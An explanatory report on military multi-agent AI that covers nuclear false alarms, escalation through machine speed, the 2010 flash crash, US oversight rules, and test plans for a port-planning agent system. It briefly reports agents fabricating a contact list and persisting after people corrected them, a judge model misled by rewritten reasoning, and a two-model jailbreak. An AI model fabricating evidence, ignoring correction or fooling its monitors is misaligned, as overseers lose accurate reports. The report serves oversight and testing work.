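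A faulty 47-cent chip caused the false missile warning by putting random 2s into a message that NORAD constantly sent to the other centers to test the circuits. Officers could see data directly from some of the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, but they still gave weight to the display. Three days later, NORAD restored the same computer configuration to reproduce the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

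A team of agents could make such a warning harder to dismiss. In the planning example, one agent might falsely report a missile launch against the port. A second would add it to the common operating picture, and others would propose dispersing aircraft and moving air defenses. The officer would see several consistent entries instead of one odd number. If the staff carried out the proposals, the enemy could see the aircraft moving and take this as preparation for an attack.

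On September 26, 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused Soviet satellites to report one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the report false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

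Petrov could not have stopped the warning from spreading, because an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Accounts conflict over how close the incident came to war. Some describe a Soviet policy of launching on warning. According to others, Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory, and several levels of command above Petrov would have had to accept the alarm.

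In 1983, the small number of missiles reported helped Stanislav Petrov recognize a false alarm. The same reasoning would have misled the Americans in 1980, when a display falsely showed hundreds and then thousands of missiles. Separate sensors were useful in both cases. An agent that merges satellite and radar reports into one estimate could hide a disagreement between them that an officer needs to see.

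### The option list leaves out restraint

The checklists that the American officers followed in 1980 had no entry for distrusting the display. Agents that write a commander's options could leave a similar gap. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated options that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions." Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, and presents this as a risk, not as something already observed.

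Suppose a satellite image in the planning example shows the enemy reserve moving. The orchestrator requests ways to stop it, and the commander receives three options, all attacks. No agent is assigned to check whether the reserve is withdrawing, or to propose waiting twelve hours for the next image or contacting the enemy through a military hotline. The commander can still decide to wait, but would have to think of it unprompted and would not have the estimates of time and risk that come with the other options.

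The orchestrator can also drop the restrained options when it shortens the list. If the agents produce ten options, two of them restrained, and the orchestrator forwards three at random, the commander sees no restrained option 47 percent of the time. If it instead ranked the options by how many enemy vehicles they destroy, it would almost certainly leave out both restrained ones.

A more open brief might help, since models in League and Dawson's game found ways out of the crisis when they could set their own aims. But it would not always work. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. An agent that repeats history could fill the list with what armies have usually done.

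An option can also look limited to the staff that proposes it but much more threatening to the enemy. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, points out that an attack on a network serving both conventional and nuclear forces could seem to endanger the nuclear arsenal. Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting command systems includes nuclear command and control. If the enemy's systems are connected in the same way, a strike subagent might recommend bombing a communications site to slow the reserve without mentioning that the site also serves nuclear forces.

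### Two systems react to each other

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, described arms races with equations in which each side's buildup depends on the other's. A simplified version treats a crisis as a series of replies:

force of the next move = k × force of the opponent's last move

If each reply uses k times the force of the one before it, the level of force after n replies is kⁿ times the starting level. The conflict grows if k is above 1 and dies down if k is below 1.

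| Reply factor (k) | Level after 10 replies | Level after 30 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 times the start | 0.04 times |
| 1.0 | No change | No change |
| 1.1 | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| 1.2 | 6.2 times | 237 times |

The two sides can have different factors. If one replies with 1.3 times the force it received and the other with 0.7 times, each pair of replies multiplies the level of force by 0.91, so the conflict shrinks even though one side always hits back harder. One side's restraint can therefore prevent escalation if it is enough to offset the other side's increases.

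A conflict can escalate even when both sides are trying to calm it, if their software overestimates the force used against them. Suppose each side intends to reply with 0.9 times the force it faces, but its software overestimates the other's moves by 20 percent. Each reply is then 1.08 times as strong as the move it answers (0.9 × 1.2), and the level of force more than doubles in ten replies.

Ten replies might take ten days if people plan each one and ten minutes if machines do. If k is 1.1, the level rises to 2.6 times its starting value in both cases, but leaders have much less time to stop the faster exchange. Suppose they need half an hour to meet and agree on a halt. A daily exchange would hardly have changed by then, while machines replying once a minute would have made 30 replies and raised the level to 17 times its starting value. Haste might also raise k, since there is less time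 to check what the other side did.

The model reduces every action to one number, and nobody has measured k for military agents. The value of k would probably change with the situation, as GPT-5.2's behavior did when Payne added a deadline. The model also leaves out physical limits. Agents can write a strike plan in seconds, but aircraft still have to fly to the target. Replies a minute apart are plausible for jamming, cyberattacks, air defense and alert orders, but much less plausible for moving a brigade.

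### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame by RAND, an American research organization, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is risky because the side sending the signal gives up some control when it most wants to be understood.

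Wong and colleagues conclude that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In the reaction model, an agent that treats a withdrawal as preparation for a new attack raises k. Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

The study was exploratory and came before today's language-model agents, so it is evidence that the mechanism is plausible but not that it is common. Later analysts raise the same concern. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of "flash wars" and adds that AI could cause escalation by changing how states judge the balance of power. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists arms races, miscalculation and machine speed as the ways AI could make people more likely to start a war. A better test of the reaction model would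 connect two current planning systems, vary the time between replies, and measure whether each reply is stronger than the move before it.

### The flash crash

Automated systems have already reacted to one another in financial markets. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program was set to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if other traders were only passing the same contracts around.

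The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as prices fell rapidly. By then, less than 1 percent of that morning's offers to buy remained. The disruption spread to other markets, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent different from those minutes earlier. Chilton (2010), one of the market's regulators, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

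Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Testing them on ordinary days would not have revealed a problem, just as testing the strike and supply subagents separately would not have revealed the bridge problem.

The futures exchange then stopped trading automatically for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and within about 23 minutes they were almost back to their starting level. A short pause was enough because one exchange ran the market and could stop everyone at once. Two opposing armies have no shared authority that can stop them both. If only one side pauses, it may fear that the other will use the time to attack. A missile strike also cannot be reversed, whereas most prices recovered the same afternoon.

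### Why agents might make escalation less likely

Governments have strong reasons not to let software start a war, and nothing in the public record shows that they plan to do so. The Pentagon describes Agent Network as advisory, and War on the Rocks reported in June 2026 that the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. People can therefore interrupt the cycle in the reaction model at every reply, if they have enough time and information to judge the agents' proposals.

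Better information could also prevent a mistaken attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says AI could give leaders more time by processing more satellite and radar data. In 1980, software that compared the false display with direct sensor data could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, provided that people still make the critical decisions.

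Faster analysis helps only if leaders use the time they gain to check it. John Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also warns that combining many sources into one picture can create false confidence. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he writes that no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. The benefits are therefore as hard to demonstrate in advance as the dangers.

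### American rules in 2026

The United States has firm commitments about launching nuclear weapons, but its rules for the software that shapes the decision are less settled. Kimball cites 2024 legislation that makes it US policy to keep requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. In a 2026 report under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the United States also promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" matters more here because it could cover warnings and option lists. But a human in the loop can still be given false information, as the officers who read the false display in 1980 were.

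The main rule for autonomous weapons is still Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text for the annual defense bill that would define it. Operators would need a way to intervene or shut a system down, and systems would have to record how they selected targets. The text would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

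That ban would not prevent any of the three kinds of escalation, because a person could still make the final decision in each. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting, which would have affected the options a president sees. A less prominent provision, which would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, may be more useful against false warnings. Before June 1980, NORAD's computers and communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, and nobody recorded it.

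The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. In October, the Center for American Progress was still calling on Congress to put strong safeguards into the defense act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The act had not become law by early December.

### Could rival states agree on limits?

According to both governments, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at their meeting on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia declared in May 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its own nuclear forces. A United Nations resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put the principle of human control into practice. Kimball notes that these political statements lack agreed definitions and any means of enforcement.

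The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must now turn the principle into operational safeguards. Kimball's proposals include keeping AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority, barring AI from choosing nuclear targets, and adding "firebreaks" that block escalation without human approval. He also wants states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026, so these proposals have no existing agreement to build on.

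Verifying how an AI system will behave would be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutron emissions to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will escalate, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors leave. Opening a system to inspection may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

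States could start with limits on behavior that the other side can see, such as advance notice of exercises with autonomous forces or a hotline for explaining accidents. Accidents may be hard to explain if even the engineers do not know why a system acted as it did. A minimum delay before automated forces retaliate would work more like the exchange's five-second pause. It would need an exception for missile defenses, which may have only seconds to respond.

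## How can these systems be tested and made more reliable?

A military that tests its own agents can see the code and the logs, but the agents' memory, tools and teammates can change after the test. The system in the field may then no longer match the one that passed. Rival states would struggle to verify each other's AI partly for a similar reason, since an owner can change the software after an inspection.

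### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It consists of claims, test evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. For the port planner, the claim might be that fewer than one in 100 sets of plans contains a serious conflict, and the evidence might be 300 test runs. The case must also include reasons to believe that those runs, on invented scenarios with tidy data, are a good guide to what the planner will do in a real headquarters.

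Richard and colleagues consider the argument that test results will hold in the field to be the weakest part of testing agents. A program office can run every required test and file good results without having a sound reason to expect the same behavior in the field. They also separate testing from the decision to field a system, in which an official weighs the results against need, cost and schedule. Their paper covers what testers can measure, but not how many failures are acceptable.

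### What military tests take for granted

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents and extracted 240 testing practices to find out what current methods assume. They counted a practice only if the document showed what testers examine, at which stage and against what standard. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They derived eight assumptions from the practices and sorted them into four groups.

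| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behavior into classes and test one case from each | Two unit transfers can look alike when only one is dangerous |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | An ally's system joins the network |
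| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory links one run to another |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents interact through text that they write during the run |
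| Supervisability | A human operator can step in to prevent harm | Agents delegate and act faster than people can follow |

Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from how agents work and ran no operational tests. Civilian experiments support some of the inferences. For example, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's matched setups differed by 18 percentage points in one round, so relying on a single trial could be seriously misleading.

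The review has other limits, most of which its authors state. Public documents leave out classified work and cover formal procedures more than the informal methods that engineers use on test ranges. The authors chose interviewees through personal relationships. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints or from other industries. The review is therefore good evidence that published practice has gaps, but not that any particular fielded system is unsafe.

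### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues found no method that could support a broad claim such as "the planner is safe." They propose ten narrower claims that better methods might support.

| Claim | What testers would have to show for the port planner |
|---|---|
| Bounded mission | It is trusted only for a stated role and setting |
| Correct path | They can recognize a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable |
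| Enforceable limits | Software checks dangerous actions against set rules before they take effect |
| Discrimination | They can tell a real change in behavior from run-to-run variance |
| Diagnosis | They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified |
| Correction | A corrected fact reaches every agent and memory that uses it, in time to matter |
| Composition | They can measure where the team behaves differently from what tests of its members predicted |
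| Interfaces | They can observe and test what the agents pass to one another |
| Attribution and propagation | They can find where an error began and how it spread |
| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group |

Developers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and speeds a car should handle, then draw test cases from that range. A military headquarters can test a multi-agent system the same way, but an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions outside the tested range.

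Checking an agent's steps as well as its answer is laborious, so developers often have a language model judge the record of a run. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. A model can help sort records for human graders, but its approval is weak evidence for certifying a system.

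None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues left it out because testing it requires human participants, and because nobody can judge whether officers trust a system to the right degree without first measuring how reliable it is. The omission is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves a large gap, since the Pentagon's public assurances rest mainly on human supervision.

### A test plan for the port planner

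The following plan applies these ideas to the planner with supply, strike and collection subagents. Its numbers are illustrative.

The planner should have a fixed, narrow role. It drafts courses of action for one brigade-sized task force, for operations of up to seven days, using a listed set of databases. It cannot issue orders or move units, and it should return any request outside its role to the staff. The testers also specify in advance that a plan has a serious fault if it destroys something that another part of the plan needs, uses more fuel or drones than the force has, or breaks a limit in the order.

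To measure how much the system's behavior varies, testers choose ten scenarios and run each one 30 times, restoring the same saved memory before every run. They also vary the wording of the order without changing its meaning. Reid and colleagues recommend this in a 2025 guide to multi-agent risk from Australia's Gradient Institute, because a small change in a prompt can alter how a whole group of agents behaves.

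Testers can insert known faults at each of the planner's eight handoffs: the order to the orchestrator, three briefs, three answers, and the finished plans to the commander. In separate runs, they omit an item, garble an item, or insert a plausible falsehood. With 30 runs for each combination of handoff and fault, this takes 720 runs. Testers can use the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues as a checklist of further faults.

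| Handoff | Example of an inserted fault | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Order to orchestrator | Delete the limit on bombarding the docks | Infer the limit from the planned landing, or ask |
| Orchestrator to strike subagent | Leave out that supplies need the main bridge | Catch the conflict when merging the answers |
| Supply subagent to orchestrator | Change 60 truckloads a day to 40 | Compare the figure with the stock and truck databases |
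| Collection subagent to orchestrator | Remove the date from an old sighting | Ask for the date or request a new image |
| Orchestrator to commander | Delete the warning that two tasks need the same drone | The reviewing officer counts the drones and rejects the plan |

Testers insert a false item into some runs and record which agents used it, which agent or officer first questioned it, and whether it was still in memory at the end. They count a warning as a catch only if somebody removes the error. They also time how long an officer takes to trace a bad plan back to its source. They use runs without an inserted fault to measure how often the system raises false alarms.

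Suppose the orchestrator catches 29 of 30 garbled truck figures but only 6 of 30 plausible false ones. The average catch rate of 58 percent would obscure how much better the system is at detecting garbled figures than plausible false ones. Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate. If the system catches the error in 24 of 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 92 percent.

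Any change, such as a new model, tool or agent, means repeating the tests on the whole team, because testing the new part by itself would not reveal how the others respond to it. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

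The planner's memory can change its behavior even when the software stays the same. To detect this, the staff can keep a copy of the system as it was when it passed testing, give the copy and the current system the same sample of real requests, and compare the answers. A difference larger than the measured variance would call for a retest, although nobody has established how large the difference should be. The copy has to stay fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline.

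### How many runs are enough?

The ten scenarios measure variance, but they are too few to estimate how often the planner fails across its whole role. For that, the testers draw 300 different scenarios at random from the role and run each once. If they find no serious fault, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. The general formula, for n independent runs without a failure, is:

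upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one run fails, the testers would need 473 runs in total to support the same 1 percent bound on the failure rate. A system within that bound could still make a dozen errors in a shift of 1,200 recommendations.

The bound is weaker when runs depend on one another. Suppose the testers reuse the 300 variance runs, which cover only ten scenarios. If a scenario contains no difficult conflict, the planner will probably pass all 30 of its runs, so the later ones add little information. The effective-number formula for correlated agents also applies to correlated runs. With a correlation of 0.2 within each scenario, 30 runs are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, and all 300 are equivalent to about 44, which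 raises the upper bound from 1 percent to about 6.6 percent.

Memory also makes test runs less independent, because a mistake the planner saves on Monday can affect every plan for the rest of the week. Restoring the same saved memory before each run reduces this dependence, but it also removes the effects of a long campaign. Drinkall's models accepted more civilian harm in later turns, so testing only from fresh starts could make a planner look safer than it is. Testers should therefore also simulate some campaigns and count each one as a single run, however many plans it produces.

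The calculation also depends on how many faults the graders catch. If they notice only half of the serious faults, a clean record in 300 runs supports an upper bound of 2 percent on the rate of serious faults, instead of 1 percent. Building scenarios around known traps makes grading easier, and ordinary software can check totals of trucks, fuel and drones. Officers can then spend their time on faults that require judgment to detect.

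Testing a system repeatedly under normal conditions is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Reid and colleagues recommend provoking them, for example by cutting a communication link or giving two agents contradictory goals. Such tests can reveal a dangerous weakness quickly, but they don't measure how often it would cause a failure in normal use.

### Safeguards and the failures they address

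| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | Missing items and vague wording | Mixed: accuracy rose sharply in one of Barrak's tests, mostly for other reasons | A false entry in the correct format |
| Source records | Guesses that look like observations | Suggestive: Wang and colleagues' annotating model favored them, but nobody reran the tasks | A genuine source that is wrong or out of date |
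| Independent checks | Errors that other evidence would expose | Strongest: a second route for evidence greatly raised success in Zhou and colleagues' test | Errors in a source that both routes share |
| Rules enforced before an action | Actions that designers can forbid in advance | Works in software tests, under a narrow range of conditions | Bad judgment within the rules |
| Staged fielding | Problems that earlier tests did not reproduce | Mainly expert guidance and practice in other industries | Rare failures, and those that extra supervision hides |

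In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments for these systems. In their example, a booking agent given a vague travel request guesses the departure airport, but if the request arrives as a form, the agent sees that the airport field is empty and asks which airport to use.

The port planner could use the same method to solve the bridge problem. The supply subagent would list every crossing its plan requires, the strike subagent would list every crossing its plan would destroy, and a few lines of ordinary code would compare the lists. This check would find the conflict every time, provided both lists were correct and used the same identifiers.

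Richard and colleagues note that software that validates each message catches malformed and out-of-range content but misses false statements that are correctly formatted, such as a report that an enemy reserve is two days away when it is one day away.

Records of where information came from can expose some of these failures. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file named as if it held the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of who made the file, and what they made it from, would have distinguished it from a real list. Using models from different companies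 did not prevent the mistake.

Such records need dates as well as names. In the Minab case, a label reading "Defense Intelligence Agency" would have been accurate but might have made the old entry look more trustworthy.

Designers enforce rules by putting a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program compares each proposed action with a written policy and blocks violations, so it doesn't depend on the agent remembering its instructions. Such a rule could stop the logistics agent from transferring the screening unit, but only if the attack plan is in the database the program reads.

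Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers prove properties of the policy before deployment, so only a quick comparison remains at the time of each action. The method suits precise limits, but engineers cannot use it to prove that a plan follows the commander's intent, because a goal stated in ordinary language is too vague to serve as a formal rule.

### Fielding in stages

Testing before deployment cannot prove that a system is reliable, so Reid and colleagues recommend evaluating it in four stages, each exposing the organization to more possible harm than the last.

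| Stage | What it could involve for the port planner |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Simplified scenarios, with the agents set up as they will be in use |
| Sandbox | Realistic data and tools, cut off from live networks |
| Pilot | One headquarters, few users and extra supervision |
| Full deployment | Normal use, with monitoring and a way to report new kinds of failure |

Each stage's results should agree with the previous stage's. If serious faults appear in 1 percent of simulated runs and 6 percent of sandbox runs, the simulation left out something important, and the staff should find out what before starting a pilot. Army Cyber Command follows a similar sequence, keeping agents in a sandbox before letting them into its network.

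Simulations tend to make failures look rarer than they will be, because they often run briefly and give agents fewer actions and cleaner information than a real operation would. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of five, a rate of 1 percent becomes an estimate of 5 percent. The factor is a matter of judgment, so the estimate is more useful as a reminder of uncertainty than as a prediction.

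A pilot can make the system look more reliable than it would be with normal staffing, because the extra officers who supervise it may settle conflicts between agents that would otherwise go unnoticed. A headquarters could run the last part of the pilot with the number of reviewers it expects to have in wartime, then have a separate team check the results.

The reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues propose slipping known errors into the recommendations and measuring how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload. If an officer approves a planted error, the staff would have to remove it before it reaches a unit. The test gives a headquarters a direct estimate of how many errors get past its officers, which an approval rate cannot provide.

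Staging works only if somebody can stop the system and return it to an earlier stage. Shutting down an orchestrator must also stop its subagents, which might otherwise keep working with nobody in charge. Richard and colleagues add that a decision to field a system should have an expiry date, and that a named person should own the risks that tests could not resolve. If a port planner is approved for 90 days, for example, its owner must produce new evidence by the end of that period or switch the planner off, even if nobody has reported a problem.

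### Test offices and rules in the United States

The Pentagon's independent test office, known as DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), has lost much of its capacity. It must assess whether the military has adequately tested the programs that DOT&E oversees. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (May 2025), the defense secretary ordered the office reduced to 30 civilian positions on the grounds that some of its functions were redundant. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives the previous number as 126 and the budget cut as almost 80 percent.

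The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the staff cut in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the remaining staff took on more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know, and warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though staffing was not the only reason. The oversight office has since recovered slightly, and GAO lists 45 authorized civilian positions for January 2026. The exact size of the original cut is uncertain because GAO's breakdown for May 2025 adds up to only 89.

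GAO's totals do not show whether Maven or Agent Network is among the 173 programs. Some fast-moving programs may avoid this scrutiny altogether. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's "middle tier" route for fielding equipment quickly falls outside the test office's formal mandate. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use it to avoid some tests.

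A different office, the chief digital and AI office, handles AI policy and has a responsible AI division whose tasks include testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the oversight office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February, when the department had 378 reported uses of AI. GAO surveyed people responsible for ten of those uses. In three cases, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, but the uncertainty matters because continuous monitoring, the last of the four stages, is the only one that can detect changes in a system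 already in use.

Congress has passed one broad requirement for assessing AI models. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, enacted in December 2025, creates a Pentagon team to assess AI models, requires assessments of major AI systems by 2028 and ends the team by 2030, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The team's framework must include testing procedures and security requirements, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

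The law is binding, but its deadline comes well after the department began using agents in operations. The law's effect will also depend largely on what the team counts as a system. The legal institute LawAI describes the framework as being for AI models. If the team assesses models one at a time, the port planner's model could pass while the bridge problem goes undetected. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires realistic testing, but it does not yet cover mission planning.

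A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next defense act includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. Models can be deployed faster without weakening testing, since software can run the port planner through hundreds of scenarios much faster than a staff could rehearse them. But this requires enough people to design the scenarios, grade the difficult cases and stop a release when the results are bad.

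In November 2026, the chief digital and AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the new office to share more information with the public, as its predecessor had. Publishing the number of test runs, the failures found and the conditions of each test would let outsiders judge the Pentagon's claims without revealing how to attack a particular system.
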